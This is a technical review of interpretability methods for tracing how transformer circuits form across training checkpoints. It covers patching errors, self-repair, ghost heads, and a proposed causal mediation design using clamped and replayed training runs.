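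### Errors in gradient estimates

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation, so it can miss a real change in a circuit. Suppose the output equals a component's activation a at an early checkpoint and a + a² at a later one, and patching changes a from 0 to 1. The true effect doubles from 1 to 2, but attribution patching estimates it as 1 both times because the gradient at 0 is 1 at both checkpoints.

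Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, express the error as

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. In the example, H is 2 at the later checkpoint, so the correction is 1, exactly the missing part. Computing it takes one extra backward pass. Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the estimate gives a reliability score. The score is 0 at the early checkpoint and 1 at the later one, where the error is as large as the estimate.

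Earlier fixes addressed errors arising in the patched component itself, for example from the curve of a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting only for local curvature made the estimates worse, with errors above 750%. During training, the estimate for an unchanged head can therefore become more or less accurate as later layers learn.

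Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with the fast estimate, then correcting only those flagged for poor reliability scores. The correction reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B when the change was divided into five smaller steps. A single-step correction adds nothing where the output is completely flat, because the gradient and curvature are both zero there. Zhang and Wang count an estimate of exactly zero as unreliable, so their procedure would at least flag the component for more steps or exact patching.

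Switching gradient methods can change the measured circuit more than moving between checkpoints does. Li and Subramani scored the same components with EAP-IG and RelP and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

### Heads that cover for each other

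Even an exact patch can give a misleading picture of how a circuit changed during training if other heads compensate for the patched head. Suppose a head contributes 2 units of logit difference at two checkpoints, and that between them another head learns to supply 1.8 units whenever the first is corrupted. Corrupting the first head lowers the logit difference by 2 at the early checkpoint but by only 0.2 at the later one, so the head appears to have lost its role even though its output is the same.

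Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair across several model families and sizes, on ordinary training text as well as on special tasks. It was usually incomplete, varied widely between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected. Self-repair therefore makes a head's score noisier as well as lower.

In GPT-2 small's name circuit, the distortion is large enough to reverse the ranking of heads. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) corrupted the name movers in otherwise clean runs and measured an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backup name movers. They then held some later components at their clean values so that these couldn't respond to the patch, and averaged over many random choices of which heads to patch and which to hold. The name movers' effect rose to 1.16, and the backups' fell to 0.60.

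Both pairs of numbers are correct. The first measures how much the intact model loses if the name movers fail, and the second comes closer to what they contribute when nothing replaces them. Researchers need both to decide whether another component has taken over a head's role. If only the first falls between two checkpoints, the model has gained a backup, but if both fall, the head itself is probably contributing less.

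### Ghost heads in OLMo-3-7B

Different measures can also give conflicting results about whether a head matters. *Ghost Heads Across Training* uses two kinds of activation patching to study OLMo-3-7B through pre-training, mid-training (a shorter stage on more selective data) and RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning without a separate fine-tuning stage first. In greedy patching, the model always chooses its most probable token, and a head has high greedy recovery if patching it restores the right answer. Distributional patching measures how far the patch shifts the model's probabilities. The two methods give similar results for most components, but some heads, called ghost heads, have high greedy recovery and almost no effect on the distribution.

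For example, if the right answer has a probability of 30.0% and a wrong answer has 30.1%, a patch that swaps the two values fully restores the right answer, even though it changes each probability by only 0.1 percentage points.

The study examined why a model can solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts long before it can reliably solve it on the first attempt. On arithmetic and two sets of mathematics problems, success within 32 attempts levelled off during pre-training, while success on the first attempt lagged far behind. Ghost heads were most prominent whenever the training objective changed, then faded within each phase. During mid-training, the patching effects concentrated in a few heads on which both measures agreed. RL-Zero improved success on the first attempt without changing success within 32, and ghost heads did not return. Two further tests, one based on sensitivity to noise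 and the other on a verifier that reranked the model's answers, suggested a diffuse shift across the whole model rather than a reorganisation of individual circuits. Ghost heads also appeared in two other model families.

The paper interprets ghost heads as a recurring training instability. They might instead appear because a change in training leaves the model nearly tied between answers, so that even a small change in its probabilities can flip the greedy answer. Both could be true, since frequent near-ties would themselves be a sign that training had unsettled the model. Checking how often random heads restore the right answer at the same checkpoints would help separate these explanations. If instability is the cause, there must also be a reason why ghost heads did not return under RL-Zero, which changes the objective from predicting text to earning rewards. In either case, a study that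 used only greedy patching could report heads joining and leaving a circuit when they had barely affected the model's probabilities.

### Attention patterns as a guide to importance

In many studies of training, researchers identify heads by where they attend instead of by patching. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested how well attention patterns predict causal importance in the fully trained Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Xu selected heads whose attention fitted each of four roles in the name circuit, replaced their outputs with averages and measured how often the right name was still the model's top prediction.

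| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most important type of head was different in each model. In Pythia, removing the heads that looked most like name movers even improved accuracy slightly. Xu suggests that the answer is already in the residual stream and these heads merely read it. However, they do matter when the S-inhibition heads are missing. Removing both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the repeated name the more likely output, while removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered it by only 33.

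The ranking also depends on the measure. In OLMoE, removing S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. This pattern is the reverse of a ghost head's. Xu recommends reporting both accuracy and logit difference.

These results don't contradict the circuits that others found with path patching. Xu counts a head as a name mover if it attends to the right name, whether or not it copies it, and the groups were not all the same size. Xu also reports a baseline in which GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, whereas the original study of the name circuit found 99.3%. The model is the same, so this unexplained difference presumably comes from the prompts or the way Xu scored the answers.

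Attention patterns are still a useful first filter for choosing heads. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) compares heads chosen by patching with heads chosen by their attention patterns in a model that handles both images and text. Patching the queries of the first group redirected the model's answer in 74.0% of cases, compared with 63.3% and 65.3% for two attention-based selections and about 2% at most for random heads.

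Xu's random controls show that a single comparison can mislead. In OLMo, removing the first random set of heads from the same layers as the S-inhibition heads raised accuracy by 5 points, which made the S-inhibition effect look infinitely specific. Over ten random sets, accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3, so the S-inhibition effect was about five times the average control effect. Even ten sets are of limited use in the first layer, because most of that layer seems essential for processing any input. Removing the five heads selected for a sequence-continuation task lowered OLMo's accuracy by 81 points, but removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 on average.

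### Components that matter for every task

Matching the layer and number of heads doesn't rule out that the circuit consists of components the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani tested this in five finished models on six tasks, including addition, logic, the name task and science questions. For each prompt, they took the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG scores. They defined a task's circuit as the components that were in this top 10% for at least half of the task's prompts.

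The circuits were highly consistent, with a median of 88.6% of each prompt's components belonging to the task's circuit. But they were not specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits shared many MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits had 17 components in common, made up of 14 MLP blocks and three heads, one of which was an attention sink.

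Individual neurons gave the opposite result. Removing a task's own neurons did 29.4 points more damage than removing those of other tasks, but only 3.9% of the neurons for a typical prompt recurred in the task's circuit. The name task was an exception, since removing its shared neurons had no effect on accuracy. Tests on learned features in Gemma-2-2B suggest why. Removing the 256 features that the name prompts had in common left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features sharply reduced the probability of the right name. The shared features probably represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name vary from prompt to prompt.

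A similarity of 0.56 between a task's circuits at two checkpoints would be weak evidence that the model still does the task in the same way, because two different tasks within the same finished model also had an average similarity of 0.56. At the level of neurons, by contrast, a low similarity may reflect the choice of prompts. The study compares sets of components, not the edges between them, so two tasks could use the same MLP blocks through different connections.

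Vaidyanathan and colleagues include specificity in a circuit's score. They measure the share of the task's performance lost when they corrupt the circuit, then subtract the average share lost on other tasks. If corrupting a circuit removes 90% of performance on the name task and an average of 70% on other tasks, its net score is only 0.2.

### A protocol for comparing two checkpoints

1. **Establish a noise floor.** Run the search several times at each checkpoint on separate samples of prompts, with the template, measure, replacement and circuit size held constant. If the circuits from one checkpoint have similarities of 0.60 to 0.75 with each other, a similarity of 0.65 between checkpoints is not evidence of turnover, but 0.30 is.

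2. **Compare with matched random circuits.** Draw at least ten sets with the same number and type of components from the same layers, and add the circuit for an unrelated task. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) uses the same random sets at every checkpoint, which keeps the choice of heads from adding noise to the comparison. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) also patches in activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens. Any recovery that remains can't depend on the particular tokens.

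3. **Test on held-out prompts.** Choose the components on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. Otherwise, components that scored highly by chance will look important at the checkpoint where the researcher selected them and seem to fade at the next.

4. **Patch the top candidates exactly.** Gradient estimates can narrow thousands of edges down to a few dozen, which researchers can then patch at both checkpoints, in both directions. Repeating the test with later heads held fixed shows whether a backup is hiding the effect. The candidates should include components that matter at only one of the checkpoints, since these are the ones that suggest turnover.

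5. **Repeat the comparison in several training runs.** New samples of prompts show how reliable the measurement is for one model, but not whether another run would develop in the same way. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trained their small model four times with different seeds. Two runs developed two induction heads each, and the other two developed only one.

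## What path-level mediation over training would require

Patching traces paths through a model whose weights are fixed, while clamping changes how the weights develop. Singh and colleagues ended their 2024 clamping study by proposing to combine the two, applying path patching or causal mediation analysis throughout training. This could show which later components a given component helped to form, as well as whether it helped the model learn. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this, although several have done parts of it.

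### The closest experiments so far

The nearest work is a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025). They again trained two-layer transformers on handwritten characters and labels, but kept each character's label fixed throughout training. The models could therefore answer either by copying the label next to the matching character, as an induction head does, or by recalling the character's label and picking it out of the sequence. They learned to copy first and later switched to recall.

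Both strategies use almost the same second layer, but the first layer's heads stop attending to the previous token and start attending to their own position. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, behaviour was nearly unchanged at every point after the initial plateau.

They then tested whether the second layer affects how the first one forms. Models learned very slowly on sequences with random labels, which only copying can solve. They learned to copy quickly when the second layer and the unembedding were fixed at their final weights from the ordinary run. Because those weights came from a model that had once copied, the researchers repeated the test with weights from a run on data that only recall can solve. Models still learned to copy with weights from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that run, but not with earlier or later ones.

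This is good evidence that the state of one part of a network can determine whether a circuit forms in another. But the experiment fixed a whole layer at a single snapshot and did not measure how much of the effect on behaviour passed through any particular first-layer head.

Other studies change the training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training examples most influenced particular heads in Pythia. Removing or adding a small fraction of these examples changed how the heads emerged, while random changes had no effect. In-context learning changed along with the induction heads, and they call this direct causal evidence for a link between the two. But the same examples, often repetitive text such as LaTeX and XML, could also have trained other components that help with in-context learning. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports that early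 data chosen to speed up one circuit also improved the model's later acquisition of memories, which again leaves open whether the effect came through that circuit.

Researchers can also intervene on the updates themselves. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) restarts training from the same initial weights and replaces every gradient g with g − UUᵀg, where the columns of U are directions that the weights may not move in. This blocks a kind of change rather than a component. Gopalani and Hu instead biased attention towards or away from the right pattern, starting at different points in training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that with a similar bias, training converged in under 1,000 steps on a task where an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000. None of these experiments separates the routes by which an early change affects the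 final model.

### Four effects of one component

"The effect of component A" can refer to at least four quantities. Let θₜ be the weights at checkpoint t, T the end of training, and Y the model's average logit difference on a task.

| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| How much does checkpoint t rely on A? | E(t) = Y(θₜ) − Y(θₜ with A corrupted) |
| What does A from checkpoint s do in checkpoint t? | X(s → t) = Y(θₜ with A from s) − Y(θₜ) |
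| How does clamping A from t₁ to t₂ change the final model? | D(t₁, t₂) = Y(θ_T after the clamp) − Y(θ_T after ordinary training) |
| How much of D passes through the later formation of component B? | A comparison of four training runs |

Activation patching measures E, and cross-checkpoint patching measures X. For L8H9, the suppressing head in Pythia-160M, Dahiya and Blondin found an E of about 2.66 at the end of training and an X of 1.60 when they put its final weights into the step-2,000 checkpoint. Neither number determines D, and measuring D requires retraining the model with L8H9 clamped.

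To measure D, the researcher must also choose what value to clamp A to. Singh and colleagues mostly gave the model a perfect version of a computation, which tests how much faster the rest of the model then learns. Holding A as it was before it formed tests what its formation contributed. The researcher should remove the clamp before the final test, because otherwise D includes the damage from running the model without A as well as any effect on what the other components learned.

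### Four training runs for components A and B

The fourth quantity comes from applying Pearl's definitions to training runs instead of forward passes. No published study has carried out this proposed design. Suppose A is a previous-token head and B is an induction head that forms later. Let Y(a, b) be the final score, where a is 0 if A trains normally and 1 if it is clamped, and b is B's trajectory through training. B(0) is B's trajectory when A trains normally, and B(1) is its trajectory when A is clamped. The scores below are invented.

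| Run | A | B | Notation | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | Develops freely | Y(0, B(0)) | 3.0 |
| 2 | Clamped | Develops freely | Y(1, B(1)) | 1.0 |
| 3 | Clamped | Replays its trajectory from run 1 | Y(1, B(0)) | 2.5 |
| 4 | Ordinary | Replays its trajectory from run 2 | Y(0, B(1)) | 1.8 |

All four runs use the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. Clamping A lowers the score by 2.0, from 3.0 in run 1 to 1.0 in run 2. With A clamped, restoring B's ordinary trajectory raises the score from 1.0 to 2.5, so 1.5 of the drop, or 75%, passes through B. With A ordinary, giving B its trajectory from the clamped run lowers the score from 3.0 to 1.8, so by this comparison the drop through B is 1.2, or 60%.

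The two answers differ because of an interaction:

1.0 − 1.8 − 2.5 + 3.0 = −0.3

In this example, B's poor development does more harm when A is also clamped. Noising and denoising differ for the same reason. Mittinty and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models*, write the four scores as

Y = β₀ + β₁a + β₂a* + β₃aa*

where a is the state of A and a* is the state of A in the run that supplied B's trajectory. Here β₀ is 3.0, β₁ is −0.5, β₂ is −1.2 and β₃ is −0.3. The effect through B is either β₂ or β₂ + β₃, and they point out that neither division is the only correct one. A researcher should therefore report both, and in units of the score as well as percentages. If clamping A did 1.5 of harm through B and 1.4 of good by other routes, the total would be only −0.1, and the share through B would be a meaningless 1,500%.

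A more precise clamp could use the idea behind path patching. B's input is the sum of what earlier components wrote, so at every training step a researcher could give B the output of a frozen copy of A while all other components receive A's real output. This would test whether B had to read from A directly to form. During training, though, a connection carries activations forward and gradients backward. B learns to use A's output, and the gradients that pass back through B change what A outputs. The researcher would have to decide whether to block one direction or both.

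### What to replay

"B's trajectory" could mean its outputs, its attention pattern or its weights at each step.

| What the run replays | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | B contributes exactly what it did in the other run | No gradient passes through B, and the outputs already contain information from A |
| Attention pattern | It refers to positions in the text, so both runs can use it | It fixes where B attends but not what B copies |
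| Weights | Gradients still flow through B to earlier components | B may not be able to read the new run's activations |

Zucchet and colleagues set the nearest precedent in training by borrowing attention patterns, but they used one fixed snapshot throughout training and for every head at once. Replaying a trajectory would mean taking B's pattern at each step from the same step of the reference run. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) does something similar within a single trained model. It patches an early layer, records how the attention patterns of selected later heads change, and replays only those patterns to measure how much of the effect they reproduce.

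Replaying outputs causes a serious problem because it cuts off gradients. In ordinary training, a previous-token head develops partly because the induction head uses it. In run 4, A is supposed to develop normally, but it would get no gradient through B. Even with gradients intact, B's altered behaviour would affect how A develops, so keeping A's development normal might require replaying A as well.

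Mediation analysis relies on what Mittinty and Vansteelandt call the composition assumption, Y(a, B(a)) = Y(a). Under this assumption, giving a patient the mediator value they would have had anyway does not change the outcome. Replay with blocked gradients breaks this assumption. Two extra runs can measure the effect of replay itself, by repeating runs 1 and 2 with each run's own trajectory of B replayed into it. If the repeat of run 1 scores 2.7 instead of 3.0, replay alone lowers the score by 0.3, and run 4 should be compared with 2.7.

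Another option is to add a constant to B's output equal to the replayed value minus B's own output. The rest of the model then receives the replayed value, but gradients still pass through B's weights. Replaying run 1 into itself would make the constant zero at every step and reproduce the run exactly. In runs 3 and 4, the gradients would be only approximate, because B's current weights did not produce the value the model used.

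### When B moves or has a rival

If A is clamped, B's function might develop in another head. A researcher who followed only B's position would conclude that B had failed to form, even though the model did the task as well as ever. Run 3 would then contain both the replacement and the replayed original. This is a realistic worry, since *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports that the leading agreement head differs between runs of Pythia-410M and often changes after behaviour has stabilised.

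A may have substitutes too. Singh and colleagues (2024) identified three previous-token heads in their finished model. Removing them one at a time suggested that only one mattered much. But when they left only one head active in each of the two layers, while preserving the second layer's values, six pairs of a previous-token head and an induction head worked, and the best pair reached 90% accuracy. Clamping one of the three heads might therefore do little, because the other two could still support the induction heads. Defining A and B as groups would be safer, with each group containing every head that performs its function in any of the runs.

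Rivals are harder to deal with. The 2025 study includes a small model of two strategies that share some parts and compete over others. With single numbers in place of its vectors, the loss is

L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] · (1 − dbc)² + α(ad)²

where b and c stand for the shared second layer, a for the first layer's part in copying and d for its part in recall. The constant μ makes recall better in the long run, and α penalises having both a and d. Suppose a and d are 0.1, as are μ and α. If b and c are also 0.1, a and d each grow at about 0.02 per unit of time. Fixing b and c at 1 raises these speeds to about 1.5 and 1.6.

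Supplying the shared part therefore speeds up both the copying circuit and the competing circuit. The loss reaches zero when a is 0 and b, c and d are 1, so copying eventually disappears. An experimenter who clamped b and c might find that this helped copying in a short run but had no lasting effect on it in a long one. Which circuit wins may also vary between runs. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) follows 12 seeds of a three-layer transformer in which three induction circuits compete, and tracks the strength of their parts to see which one wins.

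### Mediators that change over time

Statisticians face the same problem with patients. In *Efficient and flexible causal mediation with time-varying mediators, treatments, and confounders*, Díaz, Williams and Rudolph (2022) compared two drugs for opioid addiction and asked how much of the difference in illicit drug use in week 4 came through craving, which was measured weekly. Withdrawal symptoms complicate the answer because a drug can change them, and they can then affect both later craving and later drug use. In a training run, A corresponds to the drug, B to craving, and a rival circuit to withdrawal symptoms.

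The natural indirect effect would combine the craving a patient would have had on one drug with the withdrawal symptoms the same patient would have had on the other, and nobody can observe both. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) explains that measuring withdrawal doesn't solve this problem, because the drug affects withdrawal. Randomising the drug doesn't solve it either, because nobody randomises craving. Vansteelandt, Linder and colleagues (2019) developed their method for a randomised trial with this difficulty in *Mediation analysis of time‐to‐event endpoints accounting for repeatedly measured mediators*.

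An experimenter can train a neural network twice from the same starting point, and so can produce Y(1, B(0)) directly, apart from the side effects of replay. The experimenter must still decide which routes count as passing through B. If clamping A strengthens a rival that then holds back B, the route is A → rival → B → final model. Replaying B's whole trajectory includes this route in the effect through B. Díaz and colleagues likewise treat as direct only the routes that never include the mediator. Mittinty and Vansteelandt count only the routes on which the exposure affects the mediator without first going through such a confounder, and attribute the rest to the confounder.

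To follow their definition, an experimenter would have to update B at each step as if A were ordinary but the rivals were as they are in the clamped run. That would take another forward and backward pass at every step, through a model assembled from parts of both runs.

Díaz and colleagues use interventional effects, which don't require matching the same patient across two treatments. They draw the mediator's history at random from its distribution under one treatment. With G(a) for such a draw, the effect through B is the average of

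Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0))

In training, G(0) would be B's trajectory from a randomly chosen ordinary run, possibly one with a different seed. The same function forms in different heads and directions when the seed changes, so the researcher could probably transfer only something like an attention pattern between runs.

Their method also shows why records of existing runs are not enough. It assumes that researchers have measured every common cause of the mediator and the outcome, and that any mediator value possible under one treatment is also possible under the other. The second assumption fails if an induction head can never form without a previous-token head, because the induction head's ordinary trajectory then never occurs when A is clamped. Replay can force that combination, but only by putting the model in a state that training would not reach. The method also needs mediators with a limited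 number of categories. Recording only whether B was present at each of ten checkpoints would still give 1,024 possible histories, far more than the ten public runs of Pythia-160M could cover.

### The cost of searching every pair of heads

Before retraining anything, a researcher needs candidates for A and B. The simplest way to find them is to measure E for every connection between heads at every checkpoint. Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. Each pair of layers has 144 connections between heads, for a total of 9,504. Testing them all at 154 checkpoints takes 1,463,616 measurements for each pair of prompts, or three times as many if the researcher tests queries, keys and values separately.

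| Search | Pair tests per prompt pair |
|---|---|
| Every pair at 154 checkpoints | 1,463,616 |
| The same, after pruning 56% of heads | About 283,000 |
| Every pair at 10 checkpoints | 95,040 |
| Pruned heads at 10 checkpoints | About 18,400 |
| Attribution at 154 checkpoints, then exact tests of the top 100 pairs | 15,400, plus 462 passes for attribution |

The pruning rows use the average reduction that Andersen and colleagues reported and assume the remaining heads are spread evenly over the layers. Keeping 44% of heads leaves about 19% of pairs. But a head that seems irrelevant at the end of training may have mattered earlier. The induction circuits in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* overlapped their final versions by only about a third, so researchers should prune separately at each checkpoint and keep any head that passes at least one. Attribution can also miss a connection where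 the output's gradient is close to zero, which is a reason to include some randomly chosen pairs in the exact tests.

Even the full search takes little compute compared with training. With 70 prompt pairs of 14 tokens each, it would process about 1.4 billion tokens in forward passes. A single Pythia training run processes 300 billion tokens in both forward and backward passes, so the search needs roughly 0.2% as much arithmetic. Short prompts use hardware inefficiently, so the search's share of computing time would be higher. The number of head pairs also grows quickly with the number of heads. OLMo 1B, with 16 layers of 16 heads, has 30,720 pairs.

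Training would take most of the compute. Each seed needs the four runs and two replay controls, so eight seeds need 48 runs. At Pythia's full length, these would process 14.4 trillion tokens. At 10 billion tokens each, which is long enough for induction heads and name movers to form in most Pythia models, they would process 480 billion, as many as 1.6 full Pythia runs. The shorter runs would measure the effect at 10 billion tokens, and it might not last with further training.

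The storage needed depends on what the experimenter replays. An attention head in a model of this size has about 200,000 weights, which are easy to save at every step. Saving its output for every token of training would take far more space, so training the reference and replay runs side by side would be more practical.

### Gaps between checkpoints

Skipping checkpoints saves the most computation in the parts of training where the least changes. Xu's schedule for Pythia 1B jumps from step 512 to step 3,000, which skips the period when induction heads usually form and the point when the model most strongly prefers the wrong name. A better schedule would include every public checkpoint in the first few thousand steps and far fewer later, with extra ones wherever two neighbouring checkpoints differ. Even then, *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), which tracks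 unusually large activations through Pythia's training, reports that the available checkpoints show their emergence only coarsely.

Some models have no early checkpoints. Pythia 1B's first checkpoint comes after about 2 million tokens of training, but OLMo 1B's comes after 2 billion and OLMoE's after 20 billion. Xu found an induction circuit in OLMoE's first checkpoint, so the circuit formed sometime in the first 20 billion tokens, but measuring later checkpoints can't show the order in which its parts appeared.

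Clamping requires more than measurement does. To start a clamp at t₁, an experimenter needs the weights at t₁, the optimiser's stored averages and the exact order of the data that follows. Without an early checkpoint, the experimenter can study the effect of an early component only by retraining the model from the beginning.

Early checkpoints can also cause numerical problems. Xu had to evaluate Pythia 1B in 32-bit precision because some attention values early in training were too small to represent in 16 bits, which made the selectivity scores undefined.

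### Seeds, exact repetition and software

Comparing training runs isolates the effect of an intervention only if the runs differ in nothing else. For example, in *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 models of GPT-2 small's size, one for each combination of eight seeds and four conditions. Models with the same seed had identical weights up to step 199, which the researchers checked on two machines. At step 200, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch in three conditions and left the batch unchanged in the fourth.

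Fifty steps later, models that had seen a fluent passage predicted it about 0.04 nats better than models that had seen a different one, and the difference had the same sign in all eight seeds. By the end of training, at step 9,536, the difference was no longer detectable. Someone who measured only the final models would have concluded that the passage had no effect, so a study of A and B should measure the outcome at several points, not only at T.

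That single replaced sequence also moved the final weights 44% as far as a change of seed would have. A clamp would probably move them at least as far, even if A had nothing to do with B. Clamping an unrelated head of similar size as a control would show how much B changes after any disturbance. However, when Speck and Shepard averaged the weights of two such models in various proportions, the loss rose only 3% as much as it did for models with different seeds. Runs that share a seed may therefore stay similar enough for one to use the other's weights or activations, although clamping a head is a much larger change than replacing one sequence.

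The researcher needs several seeds to estimate the average effect and how much it varies. They should choose A and B using some seeds and estimate the effect using others, as with held-out prompts at a single checkpoint.

The software must insert values into a model during training and still compute the right gradients for everything else. Singh and colleagues built such a framework in 2024. Each forward pass can return all internal activations, and the user supplies replacements and a mask marking where to insert them. They were unsure whether the main existing toolkits, built to study finished models, could do this during training. Replaying a run's weights into an identical run is a useful test of any such code, because every later checkpoint should match exactly.

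Their two-layer task is a good first test of the design because the researchers already know which heads can serve as A and B. An ordinary training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. At that speed, six runs for each of five seeds would take about three and a half hours, and somewhat longer with the extra replay passes.
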